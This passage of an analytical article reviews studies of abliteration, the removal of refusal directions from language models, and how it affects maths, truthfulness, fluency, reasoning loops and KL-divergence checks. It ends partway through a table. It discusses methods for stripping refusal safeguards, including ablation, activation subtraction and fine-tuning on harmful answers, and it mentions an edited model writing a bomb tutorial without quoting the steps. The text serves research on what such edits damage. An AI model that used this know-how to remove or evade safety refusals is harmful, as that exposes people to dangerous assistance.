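Young concludes that mathematical reasoning is the ability most sensitive to abliteration. On average, the automated search reduced GSM8K scores by 7.8 pp, compared with 0.8 pp for MMLU. Yi alone accounts for 80% of the average GSM8K loss. The two single-pass tools reduced GSM8K scores by an average of 0.1 and 0.3 pp, and MMLU scores by 0.6 and 0.1 pp, so there is no sign that mathematics suffers more with these tools.

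Arditi and colleagues' 2024 results add one more clear case. Qwen 7B lost 2.0 pp on MMLU and 6.3 pp on GSM8K. The standard error of the difference between two GSM8K scores is at most 1.95 pp if the scores are independent, so Qwen's loss is at least 3.2 standard errors and remains significant after a correction for the study's 13 models. The researchers made that edit by plain weight orthogonalization, so a large loss in mathematics can occur without an automated search.

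First-token KL divergence did not predict these losses. In Young's measurements, the searched edit of DeepSeek had a divergence of 0.043, the lowest of eight models, but DeepSeek lost 4.5 pp on GSM8K. Mistral had a divergence of 0.317 and lost almost nothing. Yi was between them at 0.248 and lost the most. One would expect this if the damage builds up over a solution.

### Do refusal and mathematics share circuits?

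Young suggests that refusal may overlap with the model's circuits for mathematical reasoning, the groups of connected components that carry out this reasoning. If so, removing refusal would also remove part of what the model needs for mathematics. Young infers this from benchmark scores and did not look for the overlap inside any model.

Yi's other two edits suggest that overlap is not the full explanation. All three edits started from the same model, so any overlap in its circuits was present each time. Yet the GSM8K score fell to 52.08% after one edit and was 72.40% and 70.51% after the others. Something about the damaging edit must also have mattered, such as which layers it changed or how strongly it changed them.

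A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true. The damaging edit may have removed more refusal than the other two, and more of the shared circuits with it. After the automated search, Yi still refused 25 of 100 harmful requests, but Young gives no such count for the single-pass edits. If those edits left most refusals in place, that could explain why they didn't harm mathematical ability.

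A better test would remove more and more refusal from one model and measure its mathematical ability at each stage. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They edited a 20-billion-parameter model from their company, EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for military use. The model is based on gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. They tested 24 edited versions, which refused between 95 and 4 of the 100 harmful prompts used to tune the edit. The table shows the relative changes in score for four of these versions. ARC-Challenge is the harder part of the grade-school science test, and GPQA Diamond contains science questions that are difficult even for people with doctoral training.

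| Refusals left (of 100) | ARC-Challenge change (%) | MMLU-Pro change (%) | GPQA Diamond change (%) | GSM8K change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | −1.1 | −2.2 | −3.4 | +0.3 |
| 25 | −1.2 | −4.9 | −7.8 | −0.6 |
| 10 | −1.4 | −7.8 | −11.8 | +0.8 |
| 4 | −10.6 | −10.4 | −14.6 | −1.7 |

GSM8K did not fall significantly in any of the 24 versions, even when refusal was nearly gone and the other scores had dropped by a tenth or more. If refusal and arithmetic generally shared circuits, GSM8K should have fallen too. But school mathematics may be too easy for this model. FitzGerald and colleagues report only relative changes, but a modern reasoning model probably solves nearly all of these problems, so a small loss of reliability per step would hardly change its score. The result rules out a large overlap in this model, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. It also doesn't settle the question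 for Yi, whose circuits could be arranged differently.

In the experiment, more reasoning steps did not mean more damage. After the strongest edit, the model lost 10.6% of its ARC-Challenge score and almost none of its GSM8K score, although a GSM8K problem takes several steps and many ARC questions need little more than one fact. The difficulty of a question relative to the model's ability may matter as much as the number of steps. If a model can barely answer a question, a slight disturbance can make it answer wrongly, whether the question calls for a fact or a derivation.

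Sorting one benchmark's problems by number of steps would help separate the two explanations. In the example where an edit lowers per-step reliability from 98% to 97%, the relative loss in accuracy should be about 2% on two-step problems and 8% on eight-step problems. Young and FitzGerald et al. report only overall GSM8K scores, so their results can't be checked against this prediction.

### Reasoning models

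The formula predicts the largest losses in models that reason at length, since their answers have the most steps. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) measured four such models before and after directional ablation. Three of them, Qwen3 8B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, learned to reason by imitating a larger model's written reasoning. The fourth, gpt-oss-20b, learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers, and was also trained to consider safety rules in its chain of thought.

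The researchers ran four models on three difficult tests: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students; BBEH Mini, a small version of the BIG-Bench Extra Hard collection of reasoning tasks; and GPQA Diamond. The ablated model did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons. The losses were typically 5 to 30% in relative terms, so a model that had scored 50% would typically score between 35 and 47.5% after the edit.

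Most of the individual losses are uncertain. Yamaguchi and colleagues' error bars extend one standard error in each direction, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. If a model attempts each problem once and solves half of them, its score has a standard error of 9.1 pp. A fall from 50 to 40% is a difference of three problems, which is less than one standard error of the difference between the two scores. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the same fall would be about two standard errors.

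The agreement between the results is more convincing. If the edits had no effect and the scores only moved at random, ten or more of the twelve scores would fall about once in fifty tries. This overstates the evidence a little, because each model's three results come from the same edit and are not independent. It is still unlikely that all four models were unharmed.

It is less clear how far these losses apply to ordinary abliteration, because the direction was computed from different tokens. Arditi and colleagues took theirs in 2024 from the template markers just before the answer. For the ability tests, Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged activations over every token of the chain of thought, then subtracted the average for requests the model complied with from the average for requests it refused. A model that is going to comply usually works through the task, while one that is going to refuse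 comments on the request and the person behind it. The direction may therefore capture part of the difference between solving a problem and talking about it, as well as refusal, and removing it could easily harm the model's performance in mathematics.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also extracted a direction from the end of the prompt, as in the earlier method, and found that it generally had little in common with the one from the chain of thought. They did not run the ability tests with the end-of-prompt direction. For each edit, they chose the layer where ablation best produced compliance while keeping answers coherent and complete. They did not use the 2024 procedure's check on harmless prompts, so their edits may do more damage than necessary.

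The researchers take the losses as a sign that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. But errors accumulating over longer answers could produce the same losses, even if both kinds of model represent refusal in the same way. An edit that makes each step about 1% less reliable would cause relative losses of 5 to 30% on derivations of roughly 5 to 35 steps. Running one edited model with its reasoning on and then off would help distinguish these explanations. If refusal and ability are more entangled, the model should lose ability in both modes, whereas accumulated errors should cause most of the loss when reasoning is on.

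### More evidence from 2026

The EdgeRunner experiment supports the finding with an edit closer to the usual method, because FitzGerald and colleagues took their directions from harmful and harmless prompts rather than from the model's reasoning. GPQA Diamond scores fell in 22 of their 24 edited versions. The relative loss was small in the milder edits and reached 14.6% in the strongest, which is within the range Yamaguchi and colleagues reported. Instruction following improved slightly in every version, so the edits did not weaken all of the model's abilities.

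FitzGerald and colleagues also read cases that the original model answered correctly and a heavily edited version did not. They found no clear pattern in the type of mistake. The edited model reasoned for as long as before, but its reasoning "was simply wrong more often." This is consistent with a small loss of reliability at each step. It also suggests that the lower scores did not come mainly from answers that broke off early or never ended, although some edited reasoning models do get stuck in endless loops.

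The same researchers tested someone else's published edit of Gemma 3 12B. Although Gemma 3 12B is an ordinary chat model, the edited copy's losses follow the expected order more closely. It lost 1.2% of the original's score on the easier ARC questions and 3.6% on the harder ones, but 17.7% on MMLU-Pro, 18.2% on GSM8K and 27.8% on GPQA Diamond. Even if the original had solved only half of the GSM8K problems, the 18.2% loss would be 9 percentage points, more than four standard errors. The edited copy's first-token KL divergence was only 0.10.

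Nguyen and colleagues tested another edit of Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, allowing the model only four tokens per answer, and its score barely changed. The contrast fits the idea that damage appears when a model has to work something out in writing. But the edits and questions also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from answer length.

Qwen3 14B allows a closer comparison because both studies tested it on MMLU. Nguyen and colleagues found no loss after removing a single direction, again with four tokens per answer. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, a 2026 study of edits that remove several directions at once, let the models reason in full before answering.

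In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), Qwen3 14B's score dropped for reasons the authors could not explain, while the smaller Qwen3 8B kept its score even after they removed several directions. They had the models reason in full because they consider cross-entropy loss a poor measure of whether a model that reasons at length still works properly. The drop could be due to the longer answers or to the removal of more directions, and only testing the same edited model with and without full reasoning could separate these causes.

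Tests with reasoning switched off may miss such losses because they involve fewer steps in which an error can arise. If an edit lowers the reliability of each step from 98% to 97%, the chance of getting every step right falls by 4.5 pp over five steps and by 14.6 pp over 50. The smaller loss would be hard to detect on a benchmark of a few hundred questions, but the larger one would not. Young's 2026 study found small average losses, but it left reasoning off and so may have missed losses of this kind.

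## Why do scores on truthfulness fall?

Removing refusal lowers scores more consistently on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, than on any other benchmark. In 33 comparisons of an original model with an edited copy, the edited copy scored lower every time, usually by 2 to 7 percentage points. Nobody has established why, partly because the usual scores measure how much probability a model gives to prewritten answers, which can change without any loss of knowledge.

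### How the test works

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer wrongly. One is whether juice fasts can detoxify the body. The listed true answer is that no scientific evidence shows they can, and the listed false answers are that juice removes toxins.

In the multiple-choice version, the model doesn't write anything. The scoring software places each listed answer after the question and multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. There are two ways to turn the results into a score. MC1 uses a list with exactly one true answer and marks the question right if that answer is the most probable. MC2 uses a list that can contain several true answers and gives the share of probability that falls on them:

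MC2 = total probability of the true answers / total probability of all listed answers

The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

Suppose a question has two true answers with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15 and two false ones with 0.28 and 0.27, rescaled so that all four add up to 1. MC2 is the total for the true answers, 0.45. If the MC1 list contains the first true answer and both false ones, the true answer is the most probable and the question counts as right. If an edit then moves 0.03 from the first true answer to the first false one, MC2 falls only to 0.42, but the question counts as wrong under MC1 because that false answer is now the most probable.

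A very small change in each token's probability can move these scores because it accumulates over an answer. After Arditi and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B, its MC2 score fell from 51.7% to 48.3%. If the true answers to a question held exactly those shares of the probability, the odds in their favour would have dropped from 1.07 to 0.93, a change of 0.14 nats. Over a 12-token answer, that is about 0.011 nats per token. The same edit raised the model's average loss on its own ordinary answers by 0.018 nats per token. But a shift that affected true and false answers equally would cancel out, so any explanation must account for why the shift so regularly works against the true ones.

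### How consistent the losses are

Arditi and colleagues found a loss in all 13 of the models they edited in 2024. The table gives the changes in MC2.

| Model family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Change in MC2 (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | −4.6, −3.7, −2.5, −1.4 |
| Yi | 6, 34 | −5.9, −3.5 |
| Gemma | 2, 7 | −5.4, −2.4 |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | −3.7, −1.4, −1.0 |
| Llama 3 | 8, 70 | −3.4, −2.3 |

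The average loss is 3.2 pp (95% interval 2.2 to 4.1), nearly seven times the average loss on MMLU. With 817 questions, a single score has a standard error of up to 1.7 pp, so most of these losses would not be significant on their own if the two scores were independent. But all 13 scores fell, which would happen by chance about once in 8,000 tries.

In every family, the smaller models lost more. An ordering this perfect would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries, and MMLU scores show no such pattern. But the pattern did not hold in newer models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tested difference-in-means ablation on seven models and found losses of 3.0 to 8.3 pp on TruthfulQA, averaging 5.6. The Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters lost 7.5 pp, while the one with 1.5 billion lost 3.6. No model's score on MMLU, ARC or GSM8K changed by more than 2.6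 pp.

That study used each model's chat template, which the 2024 tests had left out. Llama 3 8B, which was tested in both, lost 4.1 percentage points with the template and 3.4 without it, so the missing template doesn't explain the loss.

The loss also appears in a published edit of Qwen3.5 27B that had about 216,000 downloads. In a 2026 test, the edited model scored 0.66 pp lower than the original on MMLU, which could be noise, but 5.75 pp lower on MC1 and 6.87 pp lower on MC2. On MC1, the original model gave the true answer the highest probability on 329 questions, and the edited model did so on 282. The publisher calls the edit a crude proof of concept, so a more careful one might have lowered the scores less.

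Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a one-person audit without peer review, compares twelve published versions of a single model. Ten are abliterations, and two are small trained add-ons. MC2 fell in all twelve, by 1.6 to 17.2 percentage points. It was the only test in the main comparison on which every version scored lower.

### Removing refusal by fine-tuning

If the loss came only from deleting a direction, other ways of removing refusal should leave TruthfulQA alone. The evidence on this is mixed.

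Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, trained eight chat models on 100 harmful questions with answers. After training, the models complied with at least 98% of harmful test requests. Most of their other abilities hardly changed. Llama 2 13B, for example, went from 54.6% to 54.5% on MMLU. TruthfulQA scores declined, although the researchers don't consider the drop significant with only 100 training examples. Arditi and colleagues cite this decline as a parallel to their own result, and it suggests that the loss isn't specific to ablation.

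The training data may be one reason scores fall. Its questions included requests for medical, legal and financial advice, which chat models tend to answer with warnings and qualifications. TruthfulQA also covers health, law and finance. Training on direct answers to such questions could make a model less likely to qualify its answers on the test.

A later experiment removed most refusals with almost no loss in truthfulness scores. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, trained Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions mixed with a smaller number of harmful requests and compliant answers. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share that drew an unsafe answer rose from 0.8% to 86%. On TruthfulQA, MC2 fell only from 52.8% to 52.6%, and MC1 from 34.8% to 34.5%. The refusal and TruthfulQA scores appear in separate tables but seem to describe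 the same trained model.

In the same experiment, two training methods designed to protect refusal kept the unsafe share on AdvBench at 12% and 3%, but MC2 fell by 9.1 and 8.0 pp. Both methods also lowered the model's average score on common-sense tests. Losing most refusals therefore doesn't always lower a model's TruthfulQA score, and more general damage can lower it even when the model keeps most of its refusals.

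### Four explanations

The four main explanations predict different patterns of loss. The table includes sycophancy tests, which measure whether a model agrees when a user asserts something false.

| Explanation | Where TruthfulQA scores should fall | What other tests should show |
|---|---|---|
| The questions are close to refused topics | Mainly in categories such as conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation | No loss on factual questions about neutral subjects |
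| The edited model is more agreeable | On questions that presuppose something false, in any category | More giving way on sycophancy tests |
| The edited model is less cautious | On questions whose true answer is a denial or a disclaimer, in any category | More confident answers where nobody knows the truth |
| The edit damages a representation of truth | In all categories | Losses on other tests of fact, including simple true-or-false statements |

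Scores by category would separate several of these, but all the results above are totals.

Arditi and colleagues lean towards the explanation based on refused topics, noting in their appendix that models with and without safety training may understandably answer questions on sensitive subjects differently. This is plausible, but the three categories they name are probably too small to account for the whole loss. If all 38 categories were the same size, these three would hold about 8% of the questions. Scores in them would have to fall by 40 pp to lower the total by 3.2 pp, and by 87 pp to produce the loss in Qwen3.5 27B. The explanation works only if many more categories cover topics close to those that models refuse, perhaps including health, law and politics. Even then, it doesn't easily explain why the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained kept its score while answering most harmful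 requests.

The appendix illustrates the point with a question that assumes UFOs are alien ships and asks why the government lies about it. The original Llama 3 8B did not refuse, but replied that the government does not lie about this and that no conclusive evidence links UFOs to aliens. The edited model said there was no definitive proof, but then suggested reasons why governments might not acknowledge "the truth", such as national security and fear of panic. This looks more like agreeableness than a loss of refusal, because the edited model went along with a premise that the original had corrected.

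Another answer in the same paper suggests otherwise. When the researchers asked an edited Llama 3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it replied that there was none and began listing evidence that the Earth is round. Two answers from two models are too few to settle the matter, and none of these studies included a sycophancy test. Agreeableness also does little to explain answers to questions like the one on juice fasts, where the user doesn't claim anything.

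A loss of caution would explain more of the pattern. Many true answers in TruthfulQA deny or qualify something, while the false ones tend to be confident assertions. Refusals also consist largely of denials and qualifications. If the refusal direction makes such wording more likely in general, ablating it would make phrases like "there is no evidence that" slightly less likely on every subject. The shift would consistently disfavor true answers, which is needed to explain the results. MMLU scores would barely change, because the options there are single letters.

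The evidence for this is only indirect, and the edited model's answer about UFOs did keep a disclaimer. A direct test would be to rewrite the true answers as plain assertions of about the same length and score both models again. If the edited model no longer scored lower, the original wording would explain the drop.

The most worrying possibility is that removing refusal damages the model's representation of truth, because this would affect answers on every subject. Broad damage should also lower MMLU scores, since choosing the right option depends on telling true statements from false ones. Those scores fall by only half a point on average, so any such damage is probably small. Narrower damage could leave MMLU scores unchanged if it affected only the model's ability to reject false beliefs that are common in its training text.

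Mahmoud and colleagues found some evidence that refusal and truthfulness are connected inside the model. They switched off attention heads, the separate units within each attention step, in Llama 3 8B and measured how this changed the probabilities of true and false answers. The heads that made false answers more likely overlapped notably with those that contributed to refusal. Editing a model to remove refusal could therefore also disturb how it handles facts.

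But their other result conflicts with a simple version of this explanation. They found a direction associated with false answers and steered the model away from it. At the strongest setting, accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, while the share of unsafe answers on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. Making the model more truthful weakened its refusals, so if the reverse also held, removing refusal should have raised TruthfulQA scores.

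Some of the loss seems to come from general damage done by imprecise edits. Across the twelve versions of Gemma 4 12B, the loss on MC2 follows the KL divergence from the original on harmless prompts (rank correlation 0.83) more closely than the share of harmful requests answered (0.40). The correlation with KL divergence is still 0.70 without the two versions that lost the most. This is a small sample from one model, but *The Geometry of Refusal* reports similar evidence. Directions learned with a penalty for changing harmless answers reduced the TruthfulQA loss by about 40% while removing a similar amount of refusal. Much of the loss is therefore not needed to make a model answer harmful requests.

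On this evidence, the most likely cause seems to be a general shift away from cautious wording, made worse by rough edits. Refused topics and agreeableness may also contribute. However, none of the comparisons includes a random-direction control, so ablating any direction might lower the score somewhat.

### Does the edited model say more false things?

A model that scores lower on a multiple-choice test doesn't necessarily make more false statements when it writes its own answers. The edited Qwen3.5 27B ranked a false answer first on 47 more questions than the original did, but in conversation it isn't limited to the test's answers. It might still say that juice fasts don't remove toxins, even if it now gives less probability to the test's wording of that claim.

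Newer models may also correct themselves before they answer. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 can write out their reasoning first, but the multiple-choice scoring doesn't let them. Abliterlitics reports that its multiple-choice scores for Gemma 4 12B are roughly 25 percentage points below the figures Google published with reasoning on. Reasoning might therefore make up for some of the loss, although long reasoning can also add errors.

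Free-text scores can also fall because the edited model declines fewer questions, even if it knows as much as before. In the free-text version of TruthfulQA, declining to answer counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. Suppose the original model declines 10% of the questions and makes a false claim in 20% of the rest, or 18% of the total. If the edited model answers every question and each answer is as reliable as before, it makes a false claim in 20% of the total, so its users see more falsehoods.

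To measure the change properly, researchers would have both models answer all 817 questions in their own words. Judges who didn't know which model had written each answer would mark false claims and count refusals separately. Arditi and colleagues print only the pair of answers about UFOs, which is hard to grade because the edited model's answer contains long speculation but opens with a statement that there is no definitive proof.

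## Does the edited model still write fluently?

Abliterated models nearly always write fluent text. In the 2026 study, Young found that at most 0.6% of any model's answers were empty, repetitive or garbled. But those tests were short and run with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, some edited models get stuck in loops and never reach an answer. One edited version of Gemma 4 12B left 24% of school math problems unanswered, compared with 7.6% for the original model.

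### Fluent, close and competent text

Text is fluent if it reads like normal language, close if the original model would probably have written it, and competent if it is correct and does what the user asked. An edited model can keep one of these qualities and lose another. Arditi and colleagues print a bomb tutorial written by an edited Gemma 7B. It is fluent, with a tidy list of materials and numbered steps, but not competent, because it relies on baking soda and citric acid, which would only fizz. This doesn't show that the edit did any damage, though, because the original model might have made the same mistake.

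Similarity to the original model's text is an imperfect measure of an edited model's competence. The edited model's solution can match the original word for word except for one wrong digit, or its explanation of a fact can be just as good but worded differently.

The most damaged model in Young's 2026 study could evidently still write coherent text. This version of Gemma 4 31B lost 53 percentage points on HumanEval, a programming test, but its changes on the other tests imply that its score hardly moved on GSM8K, where it had to write out several lines of working.

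Counting garbled answers measures fluency, and benchmarks measure competence. KL divergence and loss on the original model's own answers measure how close the edited model stays to the original. Loss on general text measures a fourth quality, how well the model predicts what people have written.

### Loss on general text and on the model's own answers

Arditi and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss for all 13 models before and after ablation. They compared ablation with another way of removing refusal, which subtracts the whole difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts at one layer. They call this activation addition because it adds the vector with a minus sign. The two methods reduced refusals by about the same amount. The table shows the average change in loss, in nats per token, where an increase means worse prediction.

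| Text | Change after ablation | Change after subtraction | Models in which ablation gave the lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (scraped text) | +0.004 | +0.160 | 13 of 13 |
| Alpaca (ready-made answers) | +0.010 | +0.093 | 9 of 13 |
| The original model's own answers | +0.023 | +0.313 | 13 of 13 |

Ablation barely changed how well the models predict general text. On The Pile, the loss fell in six models and rose in seven, and no change exceeded 0.03 nats. The loss would have risen far more in a model that had lost its grammar or much of its vocabulary.

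On the original models' own answers, the loss rose in all 13 models, by between 0.003 nats (Llama 2 70B) and 0.068 nats (Yi 34B). Nearly any change to a model would raise this loss, because the original model had chosen its most probable token at every step. The size of the rise is therefore more informative. After ablation, a typical token kept about 98% of its original probability, compared with about 73% after subtraction.

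Ablation changes activations less than subtraction does because it removes only the component they already have along the refusal direction. In the earlier three-number example, the average activation extended 7 units along that direction on harmful requests and 2 units on harmless ones. Ablation sets both to zero. Subtraction subtracts the 5-unit difference from every activation, which moves the harmful average to 2, the usual value for harmless requests, but moves the harmless average to −3, a value that rarely occurs in the model. Subtraction also shifts a token with no component along the direction by 5 units, while ablation leaves it unchanged.

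Arditi and colleagues give the same explanation and illustrate it with activations from Gemma 7B. But ablation's advantage isn't guaranteed. If harmless activations averaged 6 units along the direction and harmful ones 11, ablation would move the harmless average by 6 units and subtraction would move it by only 5.

The results on Alpaca are less clear. In four of the five Llama models, subtraction gave a lower loss than ablation, and in three of those four the loss was also lower than before the edit. These lower losses probably reflect style. Another model wrote the Alpaca answers, so an edit that happens to shift a Llama model towards the other model's style lowers its loss without making it better.

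A related experiment makes this interpretation more plausible. Arditi and colleagues also removed refusal from Llama 3 8B by fine-tuning it on harmful requests with answers written by Mistral 7B. Its loss on Alpaca fell from 1.91 to 1.63, an apparently large improvement, but its loss on the original model's answers rose by 0.078 nats, more than four times as much as after ablation. The researchers suspect that Mistral's answers resemble those in Alpaca. If so, fine-tuning made the model's output less like the original model's and more like the Alpaca text.

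These losses show that ablation disturbs next-token prediction very little, and less than subtraction or this particular fine-tuning does. But none of the tests let the edited model continue from its own words, where repetition and drift would appear. Arditi and colleagues read their edited models' output and say it stayed coherent, but they give no count.

### Garbled answers

In 2026, Young gave 1,322 prompts to each of ten original models and 42 edited ones, and a program flagged any answer that was empty, repetitive or made up mostly of unprintable characters. It flagged at most 0.6% of any model's answers, or about eight.

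The test is easy to pass, because an answer can contradict itself or wander off the subject and still pass. Young also stopped every answer at 512 tokens, roughly a page of text, and about two thirds of the answers that weren't refusals reached that limit. A model that would have started repeating itself on the second page would therefore have passed. Reasoning was switched off, so the test couldn't show whether the models get stuck in a long chain of thought.

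### Reasoning loops

In an unreviewed audit, Abliterlitics tested the original Gemma 4 12B and twelve published edited versions on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K with reasoning switched on. In this mode, a model writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, and then the answer. If it runs out of tokens before it reaches the marker, the answer is empty. Abliterlitics counts every empty answer as a reasoning loop.

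Four of the twelve versions left far more answers empty than the original did. The table shows them in order of first-token KL divergence.

| Model | Empty answers (%) | Score on all problems (%) | Score on finished problems (%) | First-token KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 | 0 |
| Version A | 19.6 | 71.4 | 88.9 | 0.24 |
| Version B | 21.2 | 68.1 | 86.4 | 0.53 |
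| Version C | 24.0 | 66.9 | 88.0 | 0.84 |
| Version D | 38.2 | 53.1 | 86.0 | 2.28 |
| Other eight versions | 6.9–8.6 | 80.6–83.4 | 87.8–90.6 | 0.05–0.28 |

Version C left 317 problems unanswered, 217 more than the original. This increase of 16.4 percentage points is about twelve standard errors, too large to be chance. The counts for the other eight versions did not differ significantly from the original's. Loops are therefore a serious fault in some edits, but not a general result of removing refusal.

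The score on finished problems hides this fault almost completely. The two scores are related by a simple formula:

score on all problems = share finished × score on finished problems

Version C finished 76.0% of the problems and answered 88.0% of those correctly, so it solved 66.9% of all problems. Its accuracy seems to have dropped by 0.7 percentage points when only finished problems are counted, but it dropped by 15.1 points, or 199 correct answers, across all problems.

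Abliterlitics argues that the score on finished problems is the better measure of ability, and that Version C's mathematics is therefore intact. The distinction is useful because being unable to do arithmetic is a different fault from being unable to stop. But the unanswered problems are unlikely to be a random sample, since hard problems need longer reasoning and so give the model more chances to get stuck in a loop. If the unanswered problems are mainly hard ones, the finished problems are easier than the full set, and a model that has become worse at mathematics can keep its score.

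Suppose a test has 700 easy and 300 hard problems. The original model finishes them all and solves 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, for a score of 84.5%. The edited model gets stuck on half of the hard problems. It solves 93% of the easy ones and 54% of the 150 hard ones it finishes. Although it is worse at both kinds, it scores 86.1% on the problems it finishes, which is higher than the original's score. Its score on all problems is 73.2%.

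A fairer comparison, which the audit doesn't give, would use only the problems that both models finished and would also report the share of empty answers. Versions B and D scored 2.3 and 2.7 points below the original on finished problems, but they may have lost more mathematical ability than that.

An empty answer isn't necessarily caused by a loop, since a model making slow progress when its tokens ran out would also leave one. The count also depends on the test setup. In an early run of the audit, 92% of the responses were empty because worked examples in the prompt sent the model into loops and a stopping rule cut its reasoning short. Abliterlitics corrected both faults and reran the test. The original model still left 7.6% of its answers empty, so only the edited model's difference from that rate can count as damage.

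These measurements don't explain why an edit causes loops, but a small drop in the model's tendency to stop might be enough. Suppose a model checks its result repeatedly and has room for ten checks. If it has a 23% chance of stopping after each check, it runs out of room on 7% of problems. If the edit lowers that chance to 13%, it runs out on 25%. These two rates of running out are close to those of the original model and Version C, even though the example assumes the edit doesn't make the model's arithmetic any worse. Someone could test this explanation by counting how often the unfinished reasoning had already reached the right answer.

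The result is consistent with Young's 0.6%, because Young's models couldn't reason at length. Not all damaged reasoning models loop. The one FitzGerald and colleagues tested reasoned for as long as before but made more mistakes. An edit can evidently make reasoning less accurate, less likely to end, or both.

### Does divergence predict lost ability?

People who edit models often use first-token KL divergence as a quick check for damage, because it takes minutes to compute while benchmarks take hours. Automated tools are designed to keep it low while they reduce refusals. The measure is useful only if a higher divergence means a greater loss of ability.

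In the 2025 study, Young measured first-token divergence for eight models edited by automated search. The values ranged from 0.043 to 1.646 and rose with residual refusal (correlation 0.87), so the models that had changed most still refused most. A high divergence can mean that the search changed a resistant model a great deal and still failed to remove its refusals. Within a single model, a stronger edit may well remove more refusal.

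The correlation depends heavily on two models, Qwen2.5 7B and StableLM 2 12B, which both had a divergence above 1.6 and refused 42 and 54 of 100 harmful requests, respectively. Among the other six models, the correlation is only 0.31, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small group. Residual refusal also doesn't measure lost ability. In the three models with benchmark scores from before and after the search, first-token divergence did not predict the loss in mathematics.

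The 2026 study allowed a better test, with 56 edited models. The change in average ability was unrelated to first-token KL divergence (rank correlation −0.03) but moderately related to teacher-forced divergence (−0.48). Different prompts may explain part of the contrast. Young measured teacher-forced divergence on new prompts, but measured first-token divergence on the same 100 prompts that the search had used to choose each edit, so the first-token values could look low partly by luck.

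First-token divergence tracks damage more closely in the audit of Gemma 4 12B, which also includes edits with a divergence far above Young's limit of 0.1. Across the twelve versions in Abliterlitics' data, those with higher divergence tend to lose more on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (rank correlation 0.73). The three versions with the highest divergence also left the most answers empty. Among the nine versions below 0.3, however, the correlation with MMLU-Pro loss falls to 0.45, which could be chance in a group that small. Version A, with a divergence of 0.24, left 19.6% of its answers empty, while another version with a divergence of 0.28 left only 6.9% empty.

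First-token divergence therefore seems able to detect severe damage but not to tell milder edits apart. A value above 0.5 is suspicious, at least in this model, but Young's results show that a value below 0.1 provides little reassurance.

### Why the first token says so little

The first token is only one of several hundred in a typical answer. For answers drawn at random from the original model, the divergence between the two models over a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each position:

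D(whole answer) = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

First-token KL divergence measures only D₁. Suppose two edits are compared on an answer of 300 tokens. The first changes only the opening word, with a divergence of 0.09 there and zero afterwards, so its total is 0.09. The second causes a divergence of 0.01 at every token, so its total is 3. Both would pass a first-token limit of 0.1, and the first edit would look nine times worse than the second. Over the whole answer, however, the second edit's divergence is 33 times larger, and it makes a typical answer from the original model about one twentieth as probable.

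The opening of a response is also an unusual place to look for damage, because refusals start there. Arditi and colleagues found that each model family begins its refusals with one or two characteristic tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". An edit that makes these tokens less likely can change the first-token probabilities even on harmless prompts, without making the model less able.

An average over prompts also doesn't show whether a few prompts changed a lot or every prompt changed moderately, which are different kinds of damage. For Version C in the Abliterlitics audit, the average divergence over 100 prompts was 0.84, but the median was only 0.08. The opening of the response hardly changed on most prompts, and a few prompts with very large changes produced most of the average.

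Teacher-forced divergence avoids the main problem because it covers every token of the answer. Even so, its rank correlation with ability is only −0.48, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how the models rank on ability. Some of the rest is noise in the benchmark scores, and some arises because an edited model can diverge from the original without becoming less able. Four published edits that Young tested had teacher-forced divergences of 0.085 to 0.151, compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for Young's own most thorough edits, yet the four hardly reduced ability.

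Teacher-forced divergence could also miss reasoning loops, because it is measured on existing text and the edited model never has to end a response itself. To find loops, testers have to let the model generate its own reasoning on hard problems and count how often it finishes.

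## Does the edit change behaviour that ability tests do not measure?

Removing refusal can change a model's judgement even on tasks it never refused. In an experiment on stock predictions, two edited models predicted rising prices 7 and 12 percentage points more often than their originals, given the same information. Edited models also refuse fewer harmless requests, which benefits users if the answers are good.

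### A task without refusals

Most benchmark questions have a right answer, so they measure a model's ability but not which way it leans when the evidence is unclear. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) measured this leaning with a task in which the model plays the research director of an investment fund. The model reads four analysts' briefs and a debate between optimists and pessimists, which an automated system prepared in advance. It then bets on whether a stock on the Warsaw Stock Exchange will rise or fall, states its confidence, lists the risks and writes one sentence criticising its own decision. Accuracy on such predictions is close to chance, so a consistent difference between two models should reflect their inclinations rather than their skill.

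Fafuła tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, each against an edited version by the same publisher. Each model made five predictions per stock per week for 60 stocks over 18 weeks, or 5,400 in total. The two originals never refused in their combined 10,800 predictions, so the edit had no refusals to remove. The table shows how the edited models differed from their originals, with 95% intervals.

| Measure | Change in Gemma 4 26B | Change in Qwen3 30B |
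|---|---|---|
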